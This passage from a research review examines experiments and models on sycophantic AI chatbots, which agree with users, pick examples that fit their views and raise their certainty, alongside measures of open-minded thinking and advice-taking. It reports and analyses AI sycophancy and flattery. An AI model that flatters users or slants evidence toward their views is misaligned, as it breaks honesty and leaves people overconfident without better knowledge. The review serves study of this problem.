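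The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the AI agreed than when it disapproved.

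| Experiment | Participants | "In the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The content of the reply affected these ratings more than a warm, human-like tone or a label identifying the writer as a person or an AI, neither of which made a significant difference. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is similar to the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

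These differences are large, but they don't show how much agreement raised people's confidence, because no group got a neutral reply or no reply. Cheng and colleagues also report the increases as percentages (62%, 43% and 25%), which imply that the average rating was about 5.1 to 5.3 after agreement in all three experiments, and between 3.3 and 4.2 after disapproval. People discussing their own conflicts might have rated themselves about 5 out of 7 before they talked to anyone, in which case the disapproving chatbot lowered their confidence and the agreeable one hardly changed it. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable concern, but a group with no advice would have avoided the problem.

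It is also unclear which group judged better. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum had at least voted against the person whose role participants took, but nobody had established who was right in the live chats. Some of those participants had presumably behaved well, and a disapproving chatbot made their view of the conflict less accurate.

### Everyday decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group that got no advice. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Seven of the 30 decisions had a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owes.

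Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to make their final choice immediately, talk for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot first, or talk with one that was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the considerations on each side of every decision and used another language model to find which came up in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the encouraging chatbot. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones on the market in September 2026, every model also gave more support than opposition.

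Without a chat, the choices of people leaning opposite ways were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly equally toward the other. The encouraging chatbot left the gap about the same as with no advice. If people had taken the chatbots' slanted advice at face value, the gap should have widened, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it.

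The two sides seem to have ended up closer mainly because of the information the chatbot gave them. They were closer when it raised more opposing considerations and stated more checkable facts, and on the seven tasks with correct answers people made smaller errors. Time spent chatting made no difference, so the conversation did more than give people time to think. Flattery predicted the outcome less well than the balance of considerations did, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found about facts.

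The finding is less certain for moral questions than for all 30 tasks together. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between the eight moral tasks and the rest, but for the moral tasks alone they estimated a narrowing of 0.07 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07. This comparison uses a slightly different measure, on which the overall narrowing was 0.14. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate narrowing on moral questions, no effect, or a slight widening.

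Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how certain they were that the best decision was close to the one they had made, for example within ten cents of the sum they gave away. They then asked how certain people were that the best decision was above a fixed threshold, such as $1.50. Every figure in the table is a difference from the group with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Encouraging chatbot |
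|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Average error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about own choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about own choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap between the two sides' certainty about direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people moved toward the middle and were surer that they had chosen well, but neither side grew surer that the other was wrong. Someone who would otherwise have given $2.20 might have given $2.00 and felt more comfortable with it. The encouraging chatbot left choices about where they would have been without advice, but it made people surer of their exact choice and moved opposite-leaning people further apart in their certainty about which side was right. An experiment that recorded only choices would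 have missed these changes in certainty.

When the researchers adjust for differences between tasks and between participants, two of these figures get smaller and are no longer statistically significant. The encouraging chatbot's reduction in error falls to 0.04, and the ordinary chatbot's effect on certainty about direction shrinks to −0.05. The increases in certainty barely change.

### Whether people discount flattery

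Conlon and Schwardmann propose that slanted advice could bring people together because users expect the slant and correct for it. In their model, two users disagree about the best answer, and the AI has imperfect information about it. The AI trades off reporting this information accurately against pleasing the user, so it shifts its message toward whatever the user already favours. Each user subtracts the shift she expects, then moves her view part of the way toward the corrected message.

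Suppose one user thinks she should put $700 of her $1,000 into a stock fund, and another thinks $300. The AI's information supports an estimate of $500, but it shifts the figure it gives each user $100 toward her own view to please her. The first user is told $600 and the second $400. Both expect this shift, so both work out that the AI's real estimate is $500. If each gives that estimate a weight of 20%, they move to $660 and $340, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $320.

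If the AI shifts its messages by $200 and the users still expect $100, they hear $700 and $300 and correct these to $600 and $400. They end up at $680 and $320, so the gap falls only to $360. In general:

Change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Here w is the weight each user gives to the corrected advice. Flattery that people fully expect has no effect on the gap, and flattery beyond what they expect widens it only if the excess is more than half the original gap. This fits the main results if participants were used to chatbots like the ordinary one and if the encouraging one flattered them more than they expected.

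The evidence that people make this correction is indirect. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users had learned from experience what to expect. But frequent users also found the chatbots more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would produce the same pattern in the model. The political experiments are evidence against the idea that people correct for bias, since participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that participants often described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair". People who think an adviser is impartial have no obvious reason to correct for its bias, though they might still discount flattery without being able to report it.

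In the model, a user becomes surer after every message, by an amount that depends on how reliable she thinks the AI is, not on what it tells her. That could explain why certainty rose with both chatbots. But it can't explain why certainty rose more with the encouraging chatbot on tasks without a correct answer, because in the model, more flattery than expected would change users' opinions without making them surer. Something else must have added to their certainty, perhaps the encouragement itself. Even in the model, the added certainty is justified only if the user is right about the AI's reliability, which is hard to learn on questions that never produce feedback.

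The model also assumes that the same answer is best for both users, which is natural for a tax bill. But when two people disagree about how much to give a stranger because they care about different things, each may have a different best answer, so moving their answers closer together is not necessarily an improvement.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, assume that users don't know the AI is slanting what it shows them. In their model, the user reasons perfectly from the evidence she gets but is mistaken about where it comes from.

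The user begins with some evidence, which gives her a probability for each hypothesis. She picks one hypothesis at random, according to these probabilities, and tells the AI. The AI replies with a new example. An unbiased AI draws the example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic AI draws it from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. The user assumes the AI is unbiased and updates by Bayes' rule.

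A person who consults an unbiased AI comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts the real examples, so she eventually finds the truth if it is among her hypotheses. If the AI is sycophantic, the examples keep matching the hypothesis she named, and she becomes more and more certain of it.

Suppose the voter is 70% sure that rent caps generally do more good than harm, and that 60% of cities with caps would show good results if she is right, and 40% if she is wrong. Each city with good results then multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each with bad results divides them by 1.5. She tells the AI her view, so it picks examples as if she were right, and 60% of them show good results. After 20 examples, 12 good and 8 bad, she is 92% sure. After 50 in the same proportion, she is more than 99% sure.

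All of this holds whether or not she is right. If caps do more harm than good, 20 cities drawn at random would typically include only 8 with good results, and her confidence would have fallen to about 32%. The AI misled her even though it invented nothing and showed her eight cities where caps failed.

If many people share her starting belief, about 70% of them will tell the AI that caps do more good than harm and become nearly certain of it, while the other 30% will tell it the opposite and become nearly certain of that. Their average belief is still 70%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general, because each example, averaged over the hypotheses people might name, appears exactly as often as the users expected. A test that looks only for a predictable shift in belief could therefore miss that the group has become much more confident without gaining any knowledge.

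A user who knew how the AI chose its examples would ignore them and stay at 70%, as she should with any chatbot that agrees with everyone. The users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model can still learn from their AI because it has information of its own, which they can use after discounting the flattery. How much someone can learn from a sycophantic chatbot therefore depends on whether she recognizes its bias and whether it has information she lacks.

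United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which an ideal reasoner can also spiral into false confidence. Each time the AI validates the user's idea, she returns with a bolder version, so her belief grows more extreme as her confidence rises.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be correct. The AI, GPT-5.1, then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as "each number is two more than the last". Someone with that guess learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but 2-8-14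 fits only the true rule and so shows them that their guess is wrong.

The researchers varied how the AI chose its sequences. In the first three conditions below, every sequence satisfied the true rule. The table shows the share of participants who found the rule and the average change in confidence from the first round to the last.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
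|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot were more confident at the end, though about 94% of them had the wrong rule. Their results were statistically similar to those of people whose AI deliberately chose sequences to fit their guesses. A fifth group, whose AI praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, found the rule 11.8% of the time, so there is no sign that praise did more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

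The difference in discovery rates between sequences that fitted a guess and sequences that contradicted it could easily be chance. The fivefold difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is much clearer, although 16% of people given random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if all the dropouts in the random group would have failed, that group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

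Because this puzzle has a correct answer, it also shows that a fall in confidence is no more a sign of good judgement than a rise. When the AI contradicted people's guesses, those who never found the rule lost 15.8 points of confidence on average, and the whole group lost 20.6. These averages imply that the few who found the rule lost roughly 50 points, even though they had moved from a wrong answer to the right one.

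### Why the results differ

The four studies compared their chatbots with different things and recorded different outcomes.

| Study | Compared with | Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Political opinions and certainty | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | Feeling in the right | Not tested separately | Higher by 1 to 2 points out of 7 |
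| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Decisions and certainty | Closer together, more certain | No closer together, more certain |
| Batista and Griffiths | Other ways of choosing examples | Finding a rule, confidence | Rule seldom found, more confident | Much the same |

The size of an effect can depend heavily on the comparison. If Rathje and colleagues had compared only their agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, they would have reported a difference in extremity of about 5 points. The control group shows that a little over half of this came from the agreeable chatbot and the rest from the disagreeable one. Cheng and colleagues' differences can't be divided this way. They show what a user could lose by choosing an agreeable adviser over a critical one, but not what she could lose by asking an agreeable AI instead of relying on her own judgment.

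The political experiments and the everyday decisions show more similar effects on extremity than their headlines suggest. The ordinary chatbot did not make opinions on gun control significantly more extreme, and it drew everyday decisions closer together. Chatbots that researchers had told to agree did worse in both settings. The agreeable chatbots made political opinions more extreme, but the encouraging chatbot did not push everyday decisions further apart. The subject may explain this difference. Many people have held their views on abortion for years and have friends who share them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had usually formed their leaning a minute earlier, about a problem they had just read. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on questions tied to their identity.

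The instructions also limit how far the studies' results apply to chatbots in daily use. The agreeable chatbots in the political experiments followed a prompt that ordinary users don't write, and Conlon and Schwardmann's encouraging chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models they checked. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot, by contrast, endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. An ordinary chatbot may therefore behave quite differently when a user describes a quarrel, where it has only one side of the story, than when a user asks about an investment, where it has facts that the user doesn't.

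The same distinction helps explain why results differed between the number puzzle and the everyday decisions. Ordinary chatbots raised confidence in both, but they reduced errors in the everyday decisions and seldom led people to the puzzle's answer. When participants had to estimate a tax bill, the chatbot could do the sum. In the puzzle, it mainly supplied a few more examples, which tended not to overturn people's first guesses. Conversations about politics or a friend's behaviour probably contain both real information and arguments picked to suit the person asking.

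The studies agree most on the finding that AI advice raises certainty, but none of them can show whether the extra certainty was warranted on a contested question. A rise of 4 points on a certainty scale might be an error in someone who was already too sure of her views on immigration, and an improvement in someone who had been needlessly hesitant. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to an answer, because certainty and accuracy rose together on their seven tasks with correct answers. That does not show that the similar rise in certainty on the other 23 tasks was just as well founded. On the seven tasks, the encouraging chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary one but improved accuracy no more, and possibly less, so people could not tell from their added certainty how much their answers had improved.

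## Questionnaires that measure open-minded thinking

When nobody can mark a person's answers, researchers can still look at how she thinks. Someone who looks for evidence against her view, and changes it when she finds some, has better grounds for being 85% sure than someone who only looks for support. Psychologists call this disposition actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and usually measure it with a short questionnaire. AOT could serve as a proxy for calibration, but most of the evidence for the questionnaires comes from questions with correct answers, and scores are least informative about how people treat the opinions they care about most.

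### The idea and the scales

The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the 1980s as a standard for good thinking. In his view, people should search longer when a question matters more, fairly consider answers they didn't favour at first, and be only as confident as their thinking warrants. By this standard, someone can be too confident even if nobody ever learns the correct answer.

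Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned the idea of actively open-minded thinking into a questionnaire in 1997. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews the revisions since. Respondents typically rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Agreeing with "A person should always consider new information" raises the score, while agreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it because researchers subtract that rating from 7. The score is the sum or average of the ratings, which some researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 4.5 becomes 70 because it is 70% of the way from 1 to 6.

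The early versions were long and borrowed items from tests of related traits such as dogmatism. *Actively open-minded thinking* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, 2018) cut the 41-item version to 17. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used eight items, and *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used seven.

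| Items | Source | Content | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Stanovich and West, 2007 | Reflection, openness to evidence, dogmatism, moral values and more | Several factors |
| 17 | Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman | A selection from the 41 | Four factors; total correlates highly with the 41-item total |
| 13 | Stanovich and Toplak | Reflection and openness to evidence, without the word "belief" | Expected reliability .84; one main factor |
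| 8 | Pennycook and colleagues | Mostly whether beliefs should follow evidence | Reliability .87 among online workers, .72 in a broader US sample |
| 7 | Haran and colleagues | Mostly the same | Reliability .61 in a later study |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The short versions differ from the long ones in content as well as length. In the 41-item version, only 10 items concern revising beliefs, compared with half or more of the items in several short versions, so results from one version may not hold for another. Baron's current 11-item version, which *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* lists in full, has more items about overconfidence than his earlier versions, so its content is the closest to calibration.

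### Gathering information before judging

Some of the best evidence that AOT is linked to good judgement comes from tasks in which people decide how much to find out before answering. In the first of three online studies by Haran and colleagues, 183 people could view screens of mixed objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, as many times as they liked, for four seconds each time. They then named the most common type, rated their confidence, and gave a range they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. In the second study, 220 people did the same tasks, but the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight.

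In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season. Before each prediction they could request up to ten facts about the teams. Four games were upsets, in which the team with the worse record won, and the researchers analysed these separately.

They also measured grit, enjoyment of effortful thinking and the tendency to hold out for the best option, but only AOT predicted performance. The table gives its correlations with each outcome, most of them calculated from the share of variance AOT explained.

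| Outcome | Objects, free looks | Objects, fixed looks | Games the favourite won | Upsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathered | .25 | Fixed | .23 | .22 |
| Accuracy: right answers | .18 | None found | .21 | −.13 (not significant) |
| Calibration: 80% ranges containing the true number | .28 | None found | – | – |
| Calibration: overconfidence | – | – | −.20 | None found |

These correlations are modest. At a correlation of .20, if you pick two people at random, the one with the higher AOT score will have the better result only about 56% of the time.

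High scorers were more accurate mainly because they gathered more information. Controlling for the number of looks removed the link between AOT and right answers and weakened the link with the 80% ranges. When everyone got the same number of looks, AOT predicted nothing. People have no prior opinions about a screen of coloured balls, so this study couldn't show whether high scorers deal better with evidence against their own views.

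There is less evidence on calibration. In the first study, people's 80% ranges contained the true number only 52% of the time, and this rate was about 11 percentage points higher for each extra point of average AOT rating. People who looked more often did not give wider ranges, so their ranges seem to have improved because their estimates were closer, not because they admitted more doubt. In the football games that favourites won, people with high AOT scores were less overconfident, but again because they were right more often. AOT did not predict lower confidence, so without the results, the researchers could not have told high scorers from low scorers by their confidence ratings.

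In the four games that ended in upsets, people who requested more facts tended to make worse predictions (a correlation of −.50), because the facts favoured the losing team. Nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets, so the benefit of AOT over all ten games must have been smaller than in the six that favourites won.

A sycophantic chatbot might create a similar problem. In Batista and Griffiths's model, each additional example from such a chatbot tends to make a user more confident in her initial view. An open-minded voter who asks it ten questions about rent caps could therefore end up more overconfident than an incurious voter who asks two.

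### Scores and what people believe

Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item version correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, including one on avoiding overconfidence. It still predicted performance on 17 of the 20 after they controlled for cognitive ability. Many of the test's problems have a tempting wrong answer, and those who agree that people should consider alternatives seem more likely to resist it.

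Pennycook and colleagues compared scores with people's beliefs instead of their performance, in three studies with 1,692 participants in total. In the first, with 375 Americans, people with higher scores tended to accept more scientific claims (a correlation of .65) and to believe less in the paranormal (−.40) and in conspiracies (−.36). Questions such as whether vaccines cause autism and whether the universe is billions of years old have correct answers, so these results are some evidence that high scorers hold better-founded beliefs. They don't show that valuing evidence led people to those beliefs, since people who already accept mainstream science may also have learned to speak well of evidence.

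High scorers also held less conservative political opinions (−.61), for example on abortion and the death penalty. This correlation is just as strong, but it supports the scale's validity only if one assumes that the liberal answers are correct. A researcher who used AOT scores to judge which side of a political dispute had reasoned better would be making that assumption.

### Why a score can mislead

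It is easy to agree that people should consider evidence against their opinions, and most people know that this is the approved answer. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, only 19% scored at or below the middle of the scale. The statements are also general, so respondents can think of an opinion they would happily give up, such as which supermarket is better. The voter might sincerely agree with every open-minded statement without thinking of rent caps. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* describes the scale as a record of how people believe they should think and "not a measure of thinking itself".

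The main reply is that scores predict behaviour even when it would win people little approval, such as deciding whether to look at some coloured balls again, and a wish to look good could hardly explain that by itself. But this reply applies to anonymous surveys in which nobody has just praised open-mindedness, and those conditions may not hold after a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers are also developing measures based on behaviour. *The Ideological Turing Test* presents one that tests whether people can state an opposing view convincingly enough to pass as someone who holds it.

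The word "belief" causes a different problem. Stanovich and Toplak usually found correlations between AOT and religiosity of −.25 to −.40, but several teams using short versions found correlations around −.6, and one found −.70. At least half the items in those short versions concerned revising beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that religious respondents think of their belief in God when they read such an item, while secular respondents think of a belief that is easier to give up. They add that they may have overlooked this for years because everyone who wrote the items was secular.

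The remedy is to write "opinion" instead of "belief". In one comparison that Stanovich and Toplak cite, this weakened the correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20. Pennycook and colleagues tried both wordings in their second study, and the share of people at or below the middle of the scale fell from 43% with "beliefs" to 20% with "opinions". Religion probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because they also reworded two other items and people may be more willing to change opinions than beliefs.

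A total score is also hard to interpret if the items measure several things. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found four factors in the AOT scale. *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale* reports that, in samples of 930 and 509 students, no set of items from the Dutch 41-item version could validly rank people from less to more open-minded. Stanovich and Toplak answer that they have since dropped the items behind three of the four factors. The remaining factor, on revising beliefs in response to evidence, was the main predictor of outcomes such as superstition. They expect their 13 items to form one main factor, based on people's earlier answers to 12 of them.

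Short versions have similar problems. *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* used seven items with a reliability of .61, and they fitted a single factor well only after the researchers removed two. Those two were about considering evidence against one's beliefs and revising beliefs in response to new information, both central to the concept. Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. With a reliability of .61, a true correlation of .40 with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as about .31, so a small study that finds no effect of AOT may have missed one because it measured AOT poorly.

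Some early AOT items, such as one that counted looking to religious authorities for moral guidance as closed-minded, almost guaranteed conservatives a lower score. Stanovich and Toplak removed these items, but *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a correlation of about .35 with liberalism remains. It also describes a later survey of 682 Americans in which the same two psychologists tried to separate open-mindedness from liberalism. They included nine contested statements that they considered poorly supported and had chosen to appeal to liberals. Liberals tended to agree with these statements, while people with high AOT scores tended to reject them. Left-wing authoritarianism also correlated positively with liberalism and negatively with AOT.

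The scale therefore measures something other than liberalism. But the survey had no matching statements that conservatives would be tempted to believe, and its result depends on the researchers' judgement of which claims lacked support. Pennycook and colleagues also found that AOT predicted beliefs more strongly among Democrats than among Republicans. Researchers studying AI advice on politics should record people's ideology as well as their AOT, or they may mistake a difference between liberals and conservatives for an effect of open-mindedness.

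### Favouring one's own side

In most studies, people with high AOT scores show no less myside bias than people with low scores. Myside bias is the tendency to look for and judge evidence in ways that favour one's own side. High scorers should show less of it, because resisting the pull of one's own view is central to Baron's idea. When Stanovich and Toplak's group asked people to list arguments on contested issues, people gave more for their own position than against it, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with AOT. Other researchers found much the same when people rated the strength of arguments. Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, but later work did not replicate this.

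The problem also appears in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, which reports two recent studies of false news. Myside bias explained, to a considerable extent, which false claims people accepted, and people with higher AOT scores were not significantly less biased.

One explanation Stanovich and Toplak offer is that AOT helps with ordinary beliefs but not with convictions, which carry emotion and form part of a person's identity. The voter may readily correct her estimate of how many homes the city built last year and still defend her view that the cap does more good than harm. Baron similarly suggests that people can endorse a norm of good thinking and follow it in most matters, but not where they are strongly committed. Another of Stanovich and Toplak's explanations is that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. Someone who shows a lot of it on one topic doesn't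 tend to show a lot on others. If that explanation is right, no questionnaire about a person's general habits could predict myside bias well.

Some myside bias may also be reasonable. If the voter has good grounds for her view of rent caps, a claim that contradicts it is more likely to be mistaken, and she is right to give it less weight. High scorers who resist such claims may therefore be doing nothing wrong. But this defence works only if her grounds are good, and nobody can establish that from her confidence. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that the scales are less useful in some of the areas where they would matter most, such as social policy and politics.

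A high AOT score is therefore weak evidence that the voter weighed a chatbot's arguments about rent caps fairly, and better evidence of how she usually thinks about questions on which she has no side.

### Who responds to a chatbot

AOT can still help show which people respond most to AI advice, which makes it a moderator (a trait that the size of an effect depends on). *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with data from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group chatted about something unrelated. About 12 days later, 623 of the participants also completed a six-item AOT scale.

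The conversation reduced belief by an additional 3.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale for each standard deviation increase in AOT. It still reduced belief by 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below the average. The evidence that AOT made a difference is weak. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0 points, and the Bayes factor was 1.09, so the data were about as likely if AOT made no difference as if it did.

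Most popular conspiracy theories are false, so a larger fall in belief usually counts as a better response. On a contested question, a larger change could mean that people who score high on open-minded thinking pay more attention to reasons, or only that they are easier to persuade. In the main experiments in *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that gave evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points, while one told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by 3.8. A similar comparison could separate the two explanations. If high scorers moved further than low scorers only when they got evidence, they would be responding to reasons and not just to pressure. Researchers could run this test on rent caps without knowing whether the caps work.

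A moderating effect of open-mindedness is easiest to interpret when people complete the scale before they get advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants completed the eight-item scale, then talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, and then decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Average confidence in the decision was about 83 out of 100 with either adviser and 79 with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues report no results for AOT, so the study doesn't show whether open-minded people used the advice differently.

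### Scores before and after a conversation

A researcher might also give the scale before and after a conversation with a chatbot and treat a higher score as a sign that the chatbot made people more open-minded. The closest test used a related questionnaire on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. In Mahjabin and Baten (2026), *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 200 people spent 12 minutes discussing humility with GPT-4.1, while 200 others talked to it about pets, firefighters or healthcare. Scores on a seven-point scale rose by 0.26 after the humility conversation and by 0.07 after the others. The difference of 0.19, or 0.46 standard deviations of the change in scores, was the same two weeks later.

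The questionnaire has six items, so 0.19 is about what would result if each person moved one step up on one item. Participants could have moved that much without reasoning differently, because the conversation had just taught them which answers a humble person would give. The chatbot had instructions to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. Participants then rated statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." The effect might have lasted because people reasoned differently for two weeks or because they remembered the lesson, and the study had no behavioural measure to separate these explanations. Mahjabin and Baten argue that a valid measure is hard to build because, for example, a polite reply in a disagreement may show humility or only a dislike of conflict.

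AOT scales are vulnerable to the same problem. If a chatbot tells the voter that good thinkers change their minds, she may lower her rating of "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" from 2 to 1 and still ignore the next argument against rent caps. Flattery could have a similar effect, since the agreeable chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments raised people's opinion of themselves. A chatbot that praises a user for seeing both sides might therefore raise both her humility score and her certainty. A study using both measures would then record growing overconfidence as an improvement in her thinking.

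A trait scale can also miss real changes, because it is designed to measure lasting differences between people and to give similar results each time. In Mahjabin and Baten's control group, scores before and after the conversation correlated at .90. Someone who had examined her view of rent caps more carefully than ever might still give the same answers about opinions in general. In the data that Costello and colleagues analysed, people who had discussed their conspiracy theory with the chatbot had almost the same AOT scores 12 days later as the control group (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations), although many had become much less sure of the theory. The conversation may have changed one belief without changing their thinking habits, or the scale may have been too general to detect a change.

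Even a fall in the score is ambiguous. A user who discovers how rarely she looks for opposing evidence may rate her humility lower than before because she now better understands what humility requires.

### Coding what people say

The items can also serve as a code book, a list of behaviours for coders to look for in a conversation transcript. An item on whether people should consider contrary evidence becomes a code for whether the voter asked the chatbot for the best case against rent caps. Other codes could record whether she considered another explanation, said what would change her mind, or gave up a claim after hearing a good objection. This measures her behaviour on the topic of interest and doesn't depend on her opinion of herself.

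Maier and colleagues show how such coding can work, although their codes concerned how people seek and give advice, not AOT. They wrote definitions after reading 20 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 then coded all 294. A research assistant independently coded about a tenth of them as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

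The two coders agreed 87% of the time on whether a participant had stated her planned donation before the adviser said anything substantial. They would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.63. Maier and colleagues dropped five codes with a kappa below 0.60. A code for whether users look for evidence against their own view might score low too, because coders have to judge why a user asked a question. "Do rent caps reduce building?" could come from a supporter of rent caps testing her view or from an opponent looking for support, so coders need to know what the user believed at the start.

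What people type also depends on whom they are talking to. Maier and colleagues' participants asked more factual questions when the adviser was an AI than when it was a person. The researchers had assigned advisers at random, so temperament doesn't explain the difference; participants probably expected the AI to know more. Similarly, users of a chatbot that volunteers both sides have little reason to ask for the other side, so they would look less open-minded than users of a one-sided chatbot who had to ask. Coders should therefore record what the chatbot offered as well as what the user requested, and compare users who had the same opportunities. A transcript can show that the voter asked for the case against rent caps, but researchers have to measure how far her belief moved to find out whether she gave it any weight.

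## Measuring how far people move toward the advice

The usual measure of a person's response to advice is weight of advice, which is how far she moves from her first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. It needs no correct answer, but it is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, and it can't show whether she was right to move. Bayes' rule can show that if the adviser's reliability is known.

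### Weight of advice

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 40, gets advice of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

Studies typically report an average of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people tend to favour their own judgement. But the average would be the same whether everyone moved 30% of the distance or three people in ten adopted the advice completely and the other seven ignored it.

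Researchers can also compute the weight for matters of opinion. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) asked 177 people to estimate the ages of 24 faces and, separately, how trustworthy each face looked. The advice was always the average estimate of an earlier group of more than 150 people, though participants didn't know this. They gave the advice a weight of 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness. The weight for age was probably too low, because the average of many guesses is usually closer to the truth than one person's guess. Nobody can say whether the weight for trustworthiness was too low or too high, because the average shows only what people tend to think of a face.

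### When the adviser agrees

The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. This seldom happens in ordinary advice experiments. Phillips and colleagues excluded 2.6% of their age trials and 1.0% of their trustworthiness trials for this reason, *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33%, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* excluded 4.64%. But a sycophantic chatbot usually agrees with the user, so excluding those trials would discard most of the data, including the conversations most likely to make people overconfident.

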